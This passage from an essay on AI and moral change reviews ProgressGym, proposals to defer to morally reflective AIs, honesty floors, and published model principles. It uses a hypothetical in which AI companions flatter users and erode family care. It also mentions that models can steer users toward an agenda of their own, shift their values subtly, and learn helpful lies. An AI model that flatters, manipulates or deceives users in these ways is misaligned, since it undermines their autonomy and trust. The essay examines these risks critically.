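Sahoo admits that organised interests could capture an assembly, and that asking what a community values may entrench values its members dispute. A community might also freely choose arrangements that lower its score, and Sahoo would respect that choice but keep the means to reverse it. An observer should worry if an assembly always renewed its mandates unchanged, if the same minority always lost, or if the systems it refused were mostly those that criticised local customs.

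### AI that follows moral change

Another approach is to build AI systems that keep up with moral change, so that they don't hold people to the values of one moment. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *ProgressGym*. They trained language models in two sizes on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 stand-ins for people of those centuries. They then tested AI systems on keeping up with the stand-ins' values from century to century and on anticipating later values. In a third task, the AI's output also changed the stand-ins, and the score depended on how close the stand-ins came to the values of later centuries.

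No method won every task. On the second, a method that only kept up with each century scored 31.7, against 31.3 for the best method that extended earlier trends. On the third, a trend-extending method led 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Nearly all their texts are in English, and the stand-ins reflect historical trends only weakly.

A deeper problem is that the second and third tasks treat closeness to later history as progress. Qiu and colleagues chose this measure to avoid assuming which direction is better, but it counts whatever people came to believe as an improvement. In the 17th century, English colonists in Virginia were moving towards hereditary slavery, and a system that extended the trend would have helped them establish it. In history (b), such a system would have predicted that people would abandon the duty to house parents, and its advice might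 have hastened the change.

Later work, including *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* and the 2025 research on lock-in that Qiu also led, has modelled how AI might keep values from changing. Neither offers a way to tell whether a change in values is an improvement.

A more ambitious idea is to have AI systems respond to moral reasons instead of trends. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that once AIs are aligned and well tested, we should hand most high-stakes decisions to those that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Such an AI might have condemned slavery long before most Europeans did. It might also have recognised what the companions were doing, but the people would have depended on it to act.

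### Fixed standards and published principles

AI systems could also keep a few standards fixed and adapt to people on everything else. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to aim for competence, with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as a "floor". Above it, systems could adapt to local conventions and legitimate differences in values. They judge competence by results rather than user approval, because people tend to reward agreement over correction. They make honesty a strict limit because a system that pursued only good results would learn to tell people helpful lies.

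An accurate assistant in 1850 would have contradicted claims that Black people were naturally inferior. But federal law that year made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, so a strictly lawful assistant would have refused to help hide them. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and don't require AI to carry out every lawful request. In history (b), their floor would rule out companions that flattered users for approval. It might allow an honest companion that gave a man the company he wanted while his father waited for a call.

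Developers have begun to publish their own principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and plays a large part in training them. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also wants people to return to Claude because it helps them, not out of compulsion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly forbid the company's models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

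A companion that followed these principles would be much less likely to cause history (b). But the principles bind only the companies that adopt them, and Anthropic acknowledges that training may not always produce the behaviour it describes. A company with good intentions may also miss small influences, such as the brief shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with Claude and two other chatbots. Repeating such experiments with each new model would be one way to check whether the principles are working.

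Critics also question whose principles these are. A commentary in Lawfare describes the ethics of Anthropic's document as Western and centred on the autonomous individual. If so, an adviser could respect a son's independence in every conversation and still gradually weaken a culture in which families make such decisions together. An assistant that tried to be acceptable to everyone in 1850 would have helped abolition only if it counted enslaved people as part of "everyone".

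Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it doesn't specify who must approve changes. He thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, which is reasonable for a draft. But even if the current principles were excellent, a people whose children learn from an AI with such a constitution would depend on a company's goodwill, so someone outside the company would need the power to object.

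### Who judges the judges?

By year thirty of history (b), the regulators, the members of the assembly and the people who write its surveys may all have companions at home. Drawing new citizens for the assembly every 18 months guards against bribery and old alliances, but not against an influence that has reached nearly everyone.

AI systems could help check the facts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who can't inspect an AI themselves might rely on authorities who can. If two rival camps trust different authorities, and the systems those authorities vouch for give the same answer, both camps have reason to believe it. Such agreement could settle whether old people have become lonelier. It would be less useful for deciding how much loneliness matters, since systems trained on much the same writing could share a bias.

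Before the companions arrive, the people could also write down what they would count as a bad result. They might name old people who say nobody visits, or children who can't explain why anyone ever lived with their parents. The later assembly could reject these criteria, but it would have to explain in public what the earlier people had got wrong. The assembly could also reserve places for people who have had little contact with digital minds, alongside heavy users.

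Such people will exist only if some communities keep their contact low. Sahoo would let communities opt out of national mandates that conflict with their values, and the same principle could cover how much contact they have with digital minds. One town might allow digital minds in its schools and newspapers. Another might accept them for medical help but not as companions, and a third might do without them almost entirely. Each town could see how parents and children in the others were faring. This wouldn't prevent history (b) in a town that welcomed companions, but people there would have a better chance of noticing it and could learn from their neighbours how to live differently.

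The United States once let communities choose whether to allow slavery. The resulting variety helped abolition, because free states gave Frederick Douglass a place to speak and showed that an economy could work without slaves. But when the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 left the choice to settlers in those territories, enslaved people, who had the most at stake, could not vote. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, even those who reached a free state could be sent back. Communities should therefore be able to choose how much contact they have with digital minds, but not whose basic rights count or who may leave.

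A daughter-in-law in a town that limits contact with digital minds should be free to consult a digital adviser in private or to move away, and the town's children need enough education to make the same choices. If a company offered free nursing only to towns that accepted its digital companions, poor towns might not be able to afford to refuse, so the government should make sure that care and companions are available separately. Because a town's wishes may change after it lets companions in, it should hold its next vote within a few years, while most residents can still remember living without them.
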